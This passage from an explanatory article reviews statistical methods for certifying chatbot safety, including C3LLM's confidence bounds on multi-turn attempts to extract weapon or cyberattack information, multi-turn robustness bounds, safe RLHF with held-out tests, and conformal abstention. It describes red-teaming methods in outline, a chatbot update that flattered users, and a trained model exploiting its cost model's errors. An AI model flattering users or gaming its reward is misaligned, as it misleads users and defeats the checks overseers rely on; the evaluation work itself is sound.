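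A chatbot could pass all of these tests and still flatter its users, because no combination of them covers everything that people mean by flattery. But a launch test can be useful without a complete definition, because it only has to show whether the new model flatters users more than the old one. Suppose an update raises the share of flattering replies from 5% to 20%, and a test detects only 30% of them, with no false alarms. In 1,000 replies from each model, it would find about 15 cases before the update and 60 after, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

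OpenAI could see the change in GPT-4o within two days of the full release, so even a crude test would probably have detected it. The result would have provided numerical evidence to support the testers' unease, which could then be weighed against the favourable user trial. Unless it included those users' histories, the same test could easily miss a chatbot that manipulated only a few users, as public tests did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

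Such a test would also lose much of its value if OpenAI used it as a reward. For this reason, Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers to keep theirs out of training. A model rewarded by their judge would learn to satisfy that judge's interpretation of ten rules.

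## Putting confidence bounds on the risk of a whole conversation

OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations but gave no sample size. A rate of 95% could come from 19 acceptable conversations out of 20, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 75%, or from 1,900 out of 2,000, which rules out a true rate below about 94%. OpenAI also picked the conversations for their difficulty, so the rate doesn't carry over to other conversations.

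*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) addresses both problems by drawing conversations at random from a predefined distribution. Its method, C3LLM, produces a confidence interval for the probability that a randomly drawn conversation contains a catastrophic reply, such as usable instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack.

### A whole conversation as one trial

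A C3LLM specification consists of a distribution D over sequences of questions, a judge J, and a definition of failure. To hold one conversation, a program draws five questions from D and puts them to the model in order, each time with the whole exchange so far. The judge returns 1 if a reply reveals the dangerous information in question and 0 if it doesn't. The conversation fails if the judge returns 1 at any turn:

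risk = P( J(rᵢ) = 1 for at least one turn i ), with the questions drawn from D

Here, rᵢ is the model's reply at turn i. The whole conversation counts as one trial with two possible outcomes, so the replies within it can depend on one another in any way. The method does not need to add up failure rates over turns, as the union bound does. It only requires the conversations to be independent, which the program ensures by starting each one afresh.

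Wang and colleagues used 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, language models wrote questions on related subjects, and the researchers kept 100. Five different questions from a set of 100 can form about 9 billion ordered sequences, so a fixed list of test conversations could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

The researchers defined four distributions over these sequences. One picks questions in no particular order and adds adversarial text to some of them. Two follow chains of questions with related meanings and differ in how they choose the last question. The fourth adapts to whether the model refused the previous question. All four represent someone trying to obtain dangerous information, so the resulting risk applies to such attempts and not to ordinary conversations.

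### From 50 conversations to an interval

For each scenario and distribution, the program held 50 conversations and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval dating from 1934. If x of n conversations fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur with probability 2.5%.

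The calculation is easiest when nothing fails. The lower limit is then 0. A model with failure rate p gets through 50 conversations without a failure with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, and setting this equal to 0.025 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 0.071

If none of 50 conversations fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0 to 7.1%. One failure in 50 gives 0.05% to 10.6%, and 16 failures give 19.5% to 46.7%. The 95% confidence means that if many researchers repeated this procedure with fresh samples, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

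A developer who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the limit for 50 clean conversations to 5.8%. This version gives the common rule of thumb that n clean trials bound the failure rate at about 3/n. With 2.5% on each side, the limit is about 3.7/n, so the number of clean conversations required is:

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean conversations needed |
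|---|---|
| 7.1% | 50 |
| 1% | about 370 |
| 0.1% | about 3,700 |
| One in a million | about 3.7 million |

With five questions each, 3.7 million conversations would produce more than 18 million replies for the judge to assess. A single failure raises the number of conversations needed for a limit of 0.1% by about half, from 3,700 to about 5,600. The developer also has to fix the number of conversations in advance, because someone who recalculates the interval after every conversation and stops when it looks good will claim too low a limit more often than the stated confidence allows.

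A sample of 50 conversations is therefore much more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. If 42 of the 50 fail, the true failure rate is almost certainly above 70%. But even a perfect model would have an upper limit of 7.1% on its failure rate, so the study could not have certified that any model fails less than 1% of the time.

### Results for three models

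Wang and colleagues tested six models. For each distribution, they took the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits across scenarios. The results for three of the models, with two of the distributions, were:

| Model | Chemical and biological, no order | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, no order | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | 0.5–13.7% | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
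| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

These three are 2025 models, and two of the other three date from 2024, so the figures don't apply to current systems, but they show how much a certificate depends on its distribution. Claude Sonnet 4 failed much more often on cybercrime when the questions adapted to its refusals, whereas DeepSeek-R1 failed more often when the questions were unordered and had adversarial text added. A developer who had certified Claude Sonnet 4 with only the unordered questions would have had an interval that was valid for those questions but a poor guide to the risk from an adaptive user.

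The medians also describe a typical scenario, not the worst one, and about half the scenarios have an upper limit at or above the median. Because the 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, as many as 14 of the 272 intervals for each model could miss the true rate even if the method works as intended.

The ranking of the models may be biased. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, the two models with the highest risk, were also two of the three models that wrote the questions. A model that will write such a question may also be more likely to answer it, so some of their failures could be due to the choice of models to write the questions. According to Wang and colleagues, Nova Premier's low rates are due in large part to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content. An interval measured with such guardrails in place describes the whole product and gives little information about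 the model without them.

### The comparison with fixed test sets

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on the same questions in two conventional ways: one at a time, and in 20 fixed sequences of five. They compared the failure rate from each test with C3LLM's lower limit across all models, scenarios and distributions. The limit was more than five percentage points higher in 1,078 of 1,632 cases (66%) for single questions and in 173 (11%) for the fixed sequences.

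The large difference for single questions arises partly because a longer conversation has more chances to fail. If each question had an independent 10% chance of failure, 41% of five-question conversations would contain at least one failure. The fixed sequences are a fairer comparison because they have the same length, and in most cases C3LLM did not show a clearly higher risk than they did. The count also leaves out cases where the fixed sequences produced the higher rate. Wang and colleagues call the comparison rough.

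The better reason to prefer C3LLM is that its result extends beyond the conversations tested. Its 50 sequences are drawn at random, so they support a claim about the whole distribution, which a failure rate on 20 chosen sequences cannot do.

### When the judge is wrong

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and report neither its error rate nor a comparison with human labels. The interval therefore bounds the probability that GPT-4o flags a conversation, which may differ from the probability that the conversation is dangerous.

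Suppose the judge flags a share s of the conversations that really fail and a share f of those that don't. If the true failure rate is p, then

flagged rate = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

If the judge misses a fifth of the failing conversations and raises no false alarms, s is 0.8 and f is 0, and the upper limit rises from 7.1% to 8.9%. But a developer also has to measure s. If the judge catches 80 of 100 conversations that experts labelled as failures, the interval for s runs from 70.8% to 87.3%. Dividing 7.1% by 70.8% gives an upper limit of 10%. Each limit is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, so the combined limit still has 95% confidence. This assumes that the judge misses failures at the same rate in the new conversations as in the labelled ones.

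False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies, independently of one another, it flags 4.9% of harmless five-reply conversations. A perfect model would appear to fail in two or three conversations out of 50. The median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological scenarios corresponds to one failure in 50, and that failure could be a false alarm. The same error rate would reduce the highest lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 only from 72% to about 71%.

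For very small risks, the judge's accuracy matters more than the number of conversations. A judge that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would report about 370 failures in 3.7 million conversations even if the model never failed. Someone would have to review every flagged conversation and find a way to estimate how many real failures the judge had missed.

### Other limits of the certificate

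The certificate applies to conversations of five questions from one distribution. Wang and colleagues tried other lengths on one scenario and found that longer conversations generally had a higher risk for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, but length made little difference for the other two models. A result for five questions therefore can't be extended to a conversation of 50. Conversations with real users may also follow a different distribution, just as real users differ from a user simulator.

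The bound also applies only to one version of the model with one set of instructions and settings. Further training voids it, because the retrained model gives different probabilities to the same replies. Some training methods apply a bound before they return a model, but C3LLM tests a finished model.

In principle, a developer could derive a looser bound for a retrained model from the old one. The failure rate can't rise by more than the total variation distance between the two models' conversations, which is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between them. A divergence of 0.02 for whole conversations would add at most 10 percentage points, raising a limit of 7.1% to 17.1%. At a divergence of 2, the formula no longer limits the failure rate. Testing the retrained model directly is usually more informative.

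Finally, a user who searches for failures does not choose sequences at random. Suppose all 9 billion sequences are equally likely and only one in a million leads to a dangerous reply. There are still about 9,000 dangerous sequences, and a determined user needs to find only one. The user can also learn from each refusal. The adaptive distribution includes one simple way of learning, so its certificate covers a user who follows that rule but not a more skilful one.

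### A language for writing specifications

A certificate is unclear if its specification is unclear, and researchers often write the specification inside a long testing script, where it is hard to find. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with C3LLM, offers a small programming language for writing these specifications.

A three-question version of C3LLM, rewritten in Lumos, is a program of 12 numbered lines. The first part sets the statistical method, the confidence level and the number of samples. The next block draws each question from those related to the previous one, sends it to the model with the conversation so far, and records whether the judge accepted all three replies. Lumos runs this block the required number of times, always from the same starting state, and passes the results to the Clopper-Pearson calculation. Switching to the adaptive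 distribution takes only a few edits, so a reader can see exactly how the two specifications differ.

Chaudhary and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write Lumos programs from English descriptions. It produced correct programs for all the specifications in the paper, but only after the researchers revised some descriptions up to three times, and they judged correctness by hand. Someone still has to check the programs, which is easier when they are short, and the equivalent Python programs were about twice as long.

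Lumos adds no new statistical guarantee. Its intervals are valid only if every outside tool, including the judge, handles each run independently and doesn't change during the test. Lumos can't enforce this for a commercial model, which its owner might update partway through. Chaudhary and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the judge's accuracy, and they leave improving judges to other research.

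One of their examples shows why a specification should also state how the model chooses its words. They tested whether the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revealed private email addresses in response to adversarial prompts. When they sampled one reply per prompt with the default settings, the interval for keeping the address private was 94% to 99%. They then used a verifier called Beaver, which bounds the probability of a leak over all the replies the model could give to a prompt. Averaged over ten specifications, the interval fell to 52% to 76%. The prompts were of the same kind in both tests, but the default settings make some replies much less likely, and a user of an open model can change those settings.

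### Lower bounds for rare replies

If a dangerous reply has a probability of one in a million, sampling will almost always miss it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for such replies directly, for one fixed prompt at a time.

The possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds one token, with a probability that the model supplies. Suppose a search of this tree finds a harmful opening of three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. The model produces that opening with probability 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001. If the search finds another, separate harmful opening with probability 0.00003, the total probability of a harmful reply must be at least 0.00013. This lower bound involves no sampling error, so unlike a Clopper-Pearson limit, it needs no confidence level.

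The tree is far too large to explore completely, so Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies and use the difference to decide which branches to follow. A poor guide doesn't invalidate the bound, because it only affects where the program looks, but it leads to a lower total and a less useful bound.

On one prompt, Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, produced no harmful reply in a sample of about 1,000 tokens. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful reply was 0 to 4.9%. A search with the same token budget proved that the probability was at least 6 in 10 million.

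That result shows that the risk is not zero, but the true probability could still be anywhere from 6 in 10 million to about 5%, a roughly 80,000-fold range. More searching can only raise the lower bound, so it can't show that the risk is small. To certify safety, a developer needs the upper bound, which in this study still came from ordinary sampling.

The bound also depends strongly on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable tokens. The proven probability was 6 in 10 million at a temperature of 0.8, but only about 4 in 10 million trillion at 0.2, which is more than a trillion times lower. A certificate for a low temperature can therefore be of little use to someone who runs the model at a different one.

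The bound also depends on how harm is defined. In three of the experiments, a program counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. A reply that mentioned one of them in a warning would count too, so the method bounds the risk of those terms appearing, but not necessarily the risk of harm. The method requires that a reply, once counted as harmful, stays harmful whatever text follows. A list of forbidden terms meets this requirement, but a judge that might excuse an opening after reading the rest does not.

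The approach would be difficult to extend to conversations because the search needs the probability of every step, and nobody knows the probabilities of a real user's messages. A developer could apply it to one fixed sequence of messages, or to a distribution like those in C3LLM, but the result would have the same limits on which users it covers. The search also relies on token probabilities and internal activity, which companies usually keep private for their leading models.

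### Multiplying bounds over turns

A developer would like a limit on risk that holds even if the user chooses each message after reading the previous reply. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) attempts this by combining limits for single turns.

Let p be the lowest probability of staying safe for one more turn, over every safe point a conversation can reach and every message the user may send. Then the conversation stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ, however the user adapts. With p = 0.95, this bound falls to 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20.

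Liu and colleagues try to improve on this by sorting conversations into groups and measuring safety separately for turns that stay within a group and turns that move between groups. In their example, 17 turns of a 20-turn conversation stay within a group and are each at least 98% safe, while the other three move between groups and are each at least 70% safe. The lower bound on the safety of the whole conversation is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%.

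They also propose a property called safety persistence, which a system has if, in every safe state, the next turn is safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region with probability at least β. They prove that the conversation then stays safe with probability at least βᵏ. They present this as an improvement whenever β is greater than p, which can never happen, because a turn can't be more likely to be safe and keep its distance than to be safe. For Llama 2, they report 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, which is possible only because both numbers are estimates.

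The bound that combines both ideas has a similar fault. Its derivation starts from the bound for groups and replaces one factor with a smaller one, so the combined bound can't be higher than the bound for groups. Yet for five turns with Llama 2, Liu and colleagues report 36% for the combined bound and 34% for groups alone. The algorithm as printed would not give 36% either. It assigns zero to every group except the one where the conversation starts, then takes the minimum over all groups, so with four separate groups the combined bound is always zero.

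These faults might be correctable, and the basic bound pᵏ is sound. The harder problem is to establish p for a real model.

The guarantee covers messages that differ from a reference message by at most five character edits, though one of the paper's examples deletes an eight-letter word. Replacing five characters in a 50-character message already allows about 10¹⁶ versions, and Liu and colleagues tested about 100 per group. If one version in a million always made the model fail, p would be zero because it depends on the worst message, but a random sample of 100 would include none of those versions 99.99% of the time.

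The bound should account for the error in each estimate. If 98 of 100 replies are safe, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the safety rate is 93%. Using that limit instead of 98% reduces the 17-turn figure from 71% to about 29%, and the bound in the 20-turn example from 24% to about 10%. Liu and colleagues apply such a correction to β, but describe the safety within each group as the plain fraction of safe replies.

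The proof holds only if the groups cover every safe conversation. The researchers formed the groups from 500 safe conversations and set each group's boundary to include only the nearest 90% of its members, so some of those 500 may lie outside the groups. Conversations with an attacker may lie further away.

Persistence requires a measured distance to the unsafe region. The main experiments did not provide one, because a program only classified each reply as safe or unsafe by checking it for refusal phrases and keywords from a list.

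Sampling can't verify the assumptions for a real chatbot, although a single bad message can refute them. They could be tested on a system like NJFun, which has restricted grammars and 62 states.

Liu and colleagues also support the bounds with tests, in which models stayed safe more often than the bounds required. GPT-4o, for example, had a lower bound of 55% for five turns and stayed safe in 78 of 100 conversations that escalated towards a harmful request. But the escalation followed prepared templates, which Liu and colleagues describe as weaker than the adaptive attack the templates are based on. They also cite an attack that succeeds against leading models 96% to 98% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it rewords messages freely, which users can also do.

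The paper also overstates the precision of these tests. It reports that the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for its 100-trial results extend at most five percentage points either way, but for 55 safe conversations out of 100, the interval runs from 44.7% to 65.0%.

Multiplying over turns also doesn't reduce the amount of testing. To show that 20-turn conversations are at least 99% safe, a developer could test about 367 of them, or about 7,340 replies, without a failure. To reach 99% by multiplication, each turn has to be at least 99.95% safe, and showing that for even one group of conversations also takes about 7,340 clean replies. For a known distribution, the developer may as well test whole conversations. Multiplication would be useful if it covered users who deliberately look for the worst message, but then the developer has to find that message or prove that it doesn't exist.

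## Training that returns no model unless it passes a safety test

C3LLM measures a finished model and leaves its developer to decide what to do with the result. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, made a safety test the last step of training. Their method, high-confidence safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), sets aside part of the data before training. If the trained model's average harmfulness on that part is not clearly below a threshold, the method returns the message "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

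### A promise about the algorithm

The design goes back to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), in which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues describe Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. Most learning algorithms look for the solution with the highest score. A Seldonian algorithm must also satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a produces from the data, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above 0 unacceptable. The user chooses g and δ, the largest acceptable probability of an unacceptable solution. The probability is over the random data, so the promise concerns the algorithm before anyone knows which data it will receive.

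One of their examples is setting insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Here g is the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, although its reward penalised low blood sugar. In 200 simulated trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed one. It needed three to six months of data to find improvements, and until then it kept the current treatment.

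### Harmfulness as a constraint

Chittepu and colleagues applied this framework to *Safe RLHF*, a method from Peking University (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). For that method, crowdworkers labeled each reply as safe or harmful, and ranked replies to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a second network, the cost model, learned to give more harmful replies a higher score.

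Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a rule for every reply: its cost must be at most 0. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only that the average cost stay below a limit. Training then maximises

average reward − λ · average cost

This looks like the weighted sums in Meta's chatbot, but the weight λ changes during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the cost is below it. Suppose reply A has reward 2 and cost 1, and reply B has reward 1 and cost −1. At λ = 0.2, A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.2, so training favours A, the more harmful reply. Once λ passes 0.5, training favours B.

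After three rounds of Safe RLHF training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model. Seven versions with fixed weights gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. However, Safe RLHF has no step that can reject a model. If training ends with the average cost slightly above the limit, or below it only on the training prompts, the developer still receives the model.

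### Splitting the data

High-confidence safe RLHF adds that step:

1. The program divides the prompts into a candidate set and a safety set.
2. It trains a candidate model on the candidate set, much as Safe RLHF does, but with a stricter limit on cost.
3. The candidate answers the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the replies.
4. The program calculates an upper bound on the candidate's true average cost. If the bound is at or below the threshold τ, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

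The limit in step 2 is stricter because training repeatedly checks the model against the candidate set, which makes the model look safer there than it is. Chittepu and colleagues add a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average before comparing the sum with τ. The stricter limit makes the candidate more likely to pass the safety test, but the guarantee comes entirely from steps 3 and 4.

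A larger safety set gives a tighter bound but leaves less data for training. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, a programming tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, uses 40% of the data to select a candidate and 60% to test it, and calls this split arbitrary. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the test.

They set δ to 0.1 and, in their main experiments, τ to 0. The guarantee is then that the method returns a model with a true average cost above 0 with probability at most 10%. It rests on three assumptions:

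- The costs in the safety test are independent draws from one distribution.
- Their average follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples.
- Users' prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in the data.

The 10% is the maximum chance that a run returns a model that breaks the limit. It does not mean that 90% of replies are harmless, or that a returned model has a 90% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose a developer runs the method 1,000 times on problems so hard that every candidate's average cost is just above the limit of 0. About 100 candidates pass the safety test by luck, and all of them break the limit. The guarantee still holds because the other 900 or so runs return "No Solution Found", which counts as safe.

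That convention suits the insulin example, where the fallback is the current treatment and the limit is defined relative to it. A chatbot developer who falls back on an older model can't assume that it meets the limit, since it may never have been tested.

The algorithm as printed is also correct only for τ = 0, though one line of code would fix it. It compares the bound with 0 and never subtracts τ from the costs, so with a threshold of −12 it would wrongly accept a model whose bound was −5.

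### Thirty candidates, no rejections

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest, with 1,000 training examples each time, and measured each result on a large separate dataset. None of the 30 models had an average cost above 0.

No failures in 30 independent runs would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. But the data for each run was resampled from the same collection, so the runs were not fully independent. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test. A method that skipped the test and returned every candidate would also have had no failures, so the experiment does not show whether the test catches bad models.

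In another experiment, the researchers lowered the threshold in steps from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the threshold at 0, −4 and −7 but missed it at −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. The researchers note that each result comes from a single run.

A language model also compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it judged the new method's reply more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged the reply less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, but the difference in harmfulness could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). Any improvement probably comes from the stricter limit during training, since the final test can only accept or reject a model.

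### A safety test worked by hand

The simplest bound to calculate is Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper describes in an appendix as an alternative to the test it uses. If every cost lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≤ sample average + (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For costs between −1 and 1, a sample of 1,000 replies and 95% confidence, the margin is 2 × √(2.996/2,000), or 0.077. To pass a threshold of 0, the candidate's average cost on the safety set must be −0.077 or lower. Four times as many replies would halve the margin.

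The paper's own experiments use Student's t-test, in which the margin depends on how much the costs vary:

margin = t · (standard deviation of the costs) / √n

For 1,000 replies and 95% confidence, t is about 1.65. If the standard deviation is 0.11, the margin is 0.006, less than a tenth of the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. A model only slightly better than the threshold can therefore pass.

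The smaller margin depends on the assumption of normality, which is weakest when harm is rare and severe. Suppose one reply in 500 is harmful and has a cost of 1, and every other reply has a cost of −0.001. The true average is about 0.001, so the model should fail. But a sample of 1,000 replies has a 13.5% chance of containing no harmful reply, in which case the sample average is −0.001, the standard deviation is zero, and the model passes. The test is supposed to limit the chance of a wrong pass to 5%. Hoeffding's bound would reject the model, because its margin always allows for costs that the sample missed.

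Hoeffding's bound requires the costs to have known limits. A cost model's scores usually have none, so the developer would have to cap them. With a cap of 1, a catastrophic reply counts no more than any other reply that reaches the cap.

### What a low average allows

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 replies in the safety set have a cost of 1 and the other 990 have a cost of −0.1. The average is (10 − 99)/1,000 = −0.089. This is below −0.077, the threshold with Hoeffding's larger margin, so the model passes even though one reply in a hundred is as harmful as the scale allows.

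Harmless replies with very low costs, such as very polite refusals, can offset much more harm in the average. If they all had a cost of −1, a model could give the worst possible reply 46% of the time and still average −0.08. Dai and colleagues' original constraint would have ruled this out because it applied to every reply.

A developer can avoid this by counting harmful replies. If the cost function assigns 1 to a harmful reply and 0 to any other, the average cost is the share of harmful replies, and the model in the first example fails a threshold of 0.5%. Thomas and colleagues suggest this kind of yes-or-no measure. The Clopper-Pearson interval from C3LLM suits such counts better than Hoeffding's bound, whose margin for 1,000 replies would be nearly four percentage points. A developer could also apply the measure to whole conversations, which neither version of safe RLHF does.

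A follow-up, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), keeps the numerical costs but compares their whole distribution with the reference model's. Training can then give extra weight to the most harmful replies, and one version counted only those. The resulting model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's, yet the cost model rated 97% of its replies safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Choosing by average cost would therefore have favored the model with more replies rated unsafe. The extra safety reduced helpfulness, according to the reward model. Like Safe RLHF, the method constrains training, and it does not add a held-out test.

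### The cost model's idea of harm

The safety test bounds the scores that a network assigns, so its guarantee is only as reliable as those scores. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model agreed with crowdworkers' safe or harmful labels 86% of the time, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 67% of the time. As with C3LLM's judge, a developer would have to measure these errors and widen the bound to account for them.

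The cost model's errors are more dangerous here because training has already pushed the candidate towards low scores from that same model. If the candidate has learned to exploit the model's mistakes, its replies to the safety set will exploit them too, and will also get low scores. New prompts protect against a candidate that suits only its training prompts, but protecting against one that exploits the cost model would require people or a separate judge model to score the safety set.

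A cost threshold of 0 also has no fixed meaning in Chittepu and colleagues' method. Safe RLHF uses the crowdworkers' labels to train the cost model to score harmful replies above 0 and harmless ones below. Chittepu and colleagues drop this part and train only on rankings, which determine only the differences between costs, as with Sparrow's preference scores.

In the 2026 follow-up, whose cost model also learned from rankings, the reference model's average cost was about 0, and the cost model rated only 55% of its replies safe. If the earlier cost models behaved similarly, a model could pass at τ = 0 by being slightly less harmful on average than it was before reinforcement learning. The follow-up used a limit of −10. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also criticizes learning costs from pairs of replies, calling it a structural flaw in Safe RLHF.

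### Trying again after a failure

A developer who gets "No Solution Found" will probably change something and try again. Suppose 20 candidates are all just above the threshold and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the developer would then release that model as certified at 95% confidence.

Reusing the same safety set can make the test less reliable. If a developer reads the failed replies and trains the next candidate to avoid them, the safety set has become training data. That candidate may then do well on those 1,000 prompts without improving on others.

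Using a fresh safety set removes this second problem and makes the 5% correct again for the new attempt. To keep the risk at 5% across all 20 attempts, the developer also needs a correction. The simplest is to divide the 5% by the number of attempts and run each test at 0.25%. By the union bound, the chance of any wrong pass is then at most 5%. In the Hoeffding example, this raises the margin only from 0.077 to 0.109. *SNPL* (2025), which concerns choosing among many candidate policies, also describes split data and corrections for multiple tests as the standard approaches.

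The correction can be enough without fresh data if the developer decides in advance how many attempts to make and learns only whether each model passed. In practice, a developer will want to know why a model failed, and each look at the answers leaves less of the safety set usable for later tests.

### Declining to answer

High-confidence safe RLHF meets its safety guarantee by returning no model when the model fails a safety test. Conformal risk control applies the same idea to single answers, giving each one a confidence score and withholding it if the score is below a cutoff. A program sets the cutoff so that, with a stated level of confidence, the error rate among the answers given stays below a limit α.

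In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), Kotte, an independent researcher, tested this on six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The program starts with a very high cutoff, so that the system answers only when it is most confident, then lowers the cutoff in small steps. At each step, it adds a margin to the error rate on questions with known answers and checks that the total is within the limit. With 500 answered questions, 90% confidence and the Hoeffding version of the test, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so a limit of 10% requires an observed error rate of 4.5% or less. The program stops at the first failure and keeps the last cutoff that passed.

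These repeated tests need no correction because the program tests the cutoffs in order and stops at the first failure. To accept a bad cutoff, it must first wrongly pass the first bad one it reaches, which happens with probability at most 10%. A developer who instead retries after each failure and stops at the first success has a new chance to pass by luck each time.

The price of the guarantee is the questions that the system declines. Suppose it would get 800 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the limit is 20%. Even if its confidence scores separated right from wrong perfectly, it could give only the 200 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and would have to decline the other 750. In general, if μ is the error rate when the system answers everything, and μ is above α, the share it must decline is at least

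(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Averaged over the five smaller models, some of the results for a 10% limit were:

| Task | Error rate if it answers everything | Least share it must decline |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into a fixed format | 3.3% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice humanities questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Open questions from a search engine's users | 80.4% | 78.2% |

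On the extraction task, the model passed without declining anything. On the open questions, no setting passed, even with a limit of 20%. Declining about 75% of them would have been enough only with perfect confidence scores. The best score, which measures how often repeated answers agree, ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time. Across all tasks and limits from 5% to 20%, Kotte could certify only 51 of 716 combinations with Hoeffding's bound and 80 with the most sensitive test. More accurate models would lower μ and make more limits reachable, but no statistical test can certify a limit below the minimum in the table.

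The certified combinations kept to their limits on new questions from the same datasets, with one violation in 409 over five random splits of the data. When Kotte set the cutoff on one dataset and used it on a harder one, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that kept checking the results had no violations in those 16 cases, but it needed the correct answer to every question, including the ones the system had declined, and few chatbot developers could supply those answers.

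In a conversation, unlike with these separate questions, a person whose question the system declines may rephrase it until one version passes the cutoff. This partly selects for questions on which the confidence score is wrong, so the error rate among answered questions can be higher than the calibration data suggested.

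## Which guarantees are provably out of reach, and what is offered instead

Kotte could keep error rates within a limit only by letting the system decline questions. Four mathematical results limit what better methods can do to remove such compromises and to prove that a chatbot never behaves badly, whatever anyone types. These results depend on premises that some of the systems already described don't meet.

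### Rice's theorem and finite models

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checking program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. The result applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what a program does rather than how it is written.

The password rule shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever asks for a password. For any program P, we could write a chatbot that runs P silently and asks for a password once P finishes. The chatbot would ask for a password if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell this for all programs.

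But a developer doesn't need a checker that works for all programs. NJFun's designers chose a design simple enough that they could prove their rules held. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can also be useful, as long as its other answers are right.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output. Such a model does a known amount of arithmetic for each token and always stops, so a program could in principle try every input and calculate the probability of every reply. However, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of only 20 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which a verifier that could rule out many strings at once might reduce. Rice's theorem does not show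 that such a verifier is impossible.

Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when a chatbot writes programs, because it covers questions such as whether an arbitrary script will ever delete a file. The software that runs the script can still block the deletion when the script attempts it, without having to predict it.

### Replies that training can't remove

KL-penalised training with finite rewards can make a reply rare but can't rule it out. In the earlier example, a reward of −1 at β = 0.2 cut a reply's probability from 0.01 to about 0.00007. Without the KL penalty, the probability still wouldn't reach exactly zero, because softmax gives every token a positive probability as long as the scores are finite.

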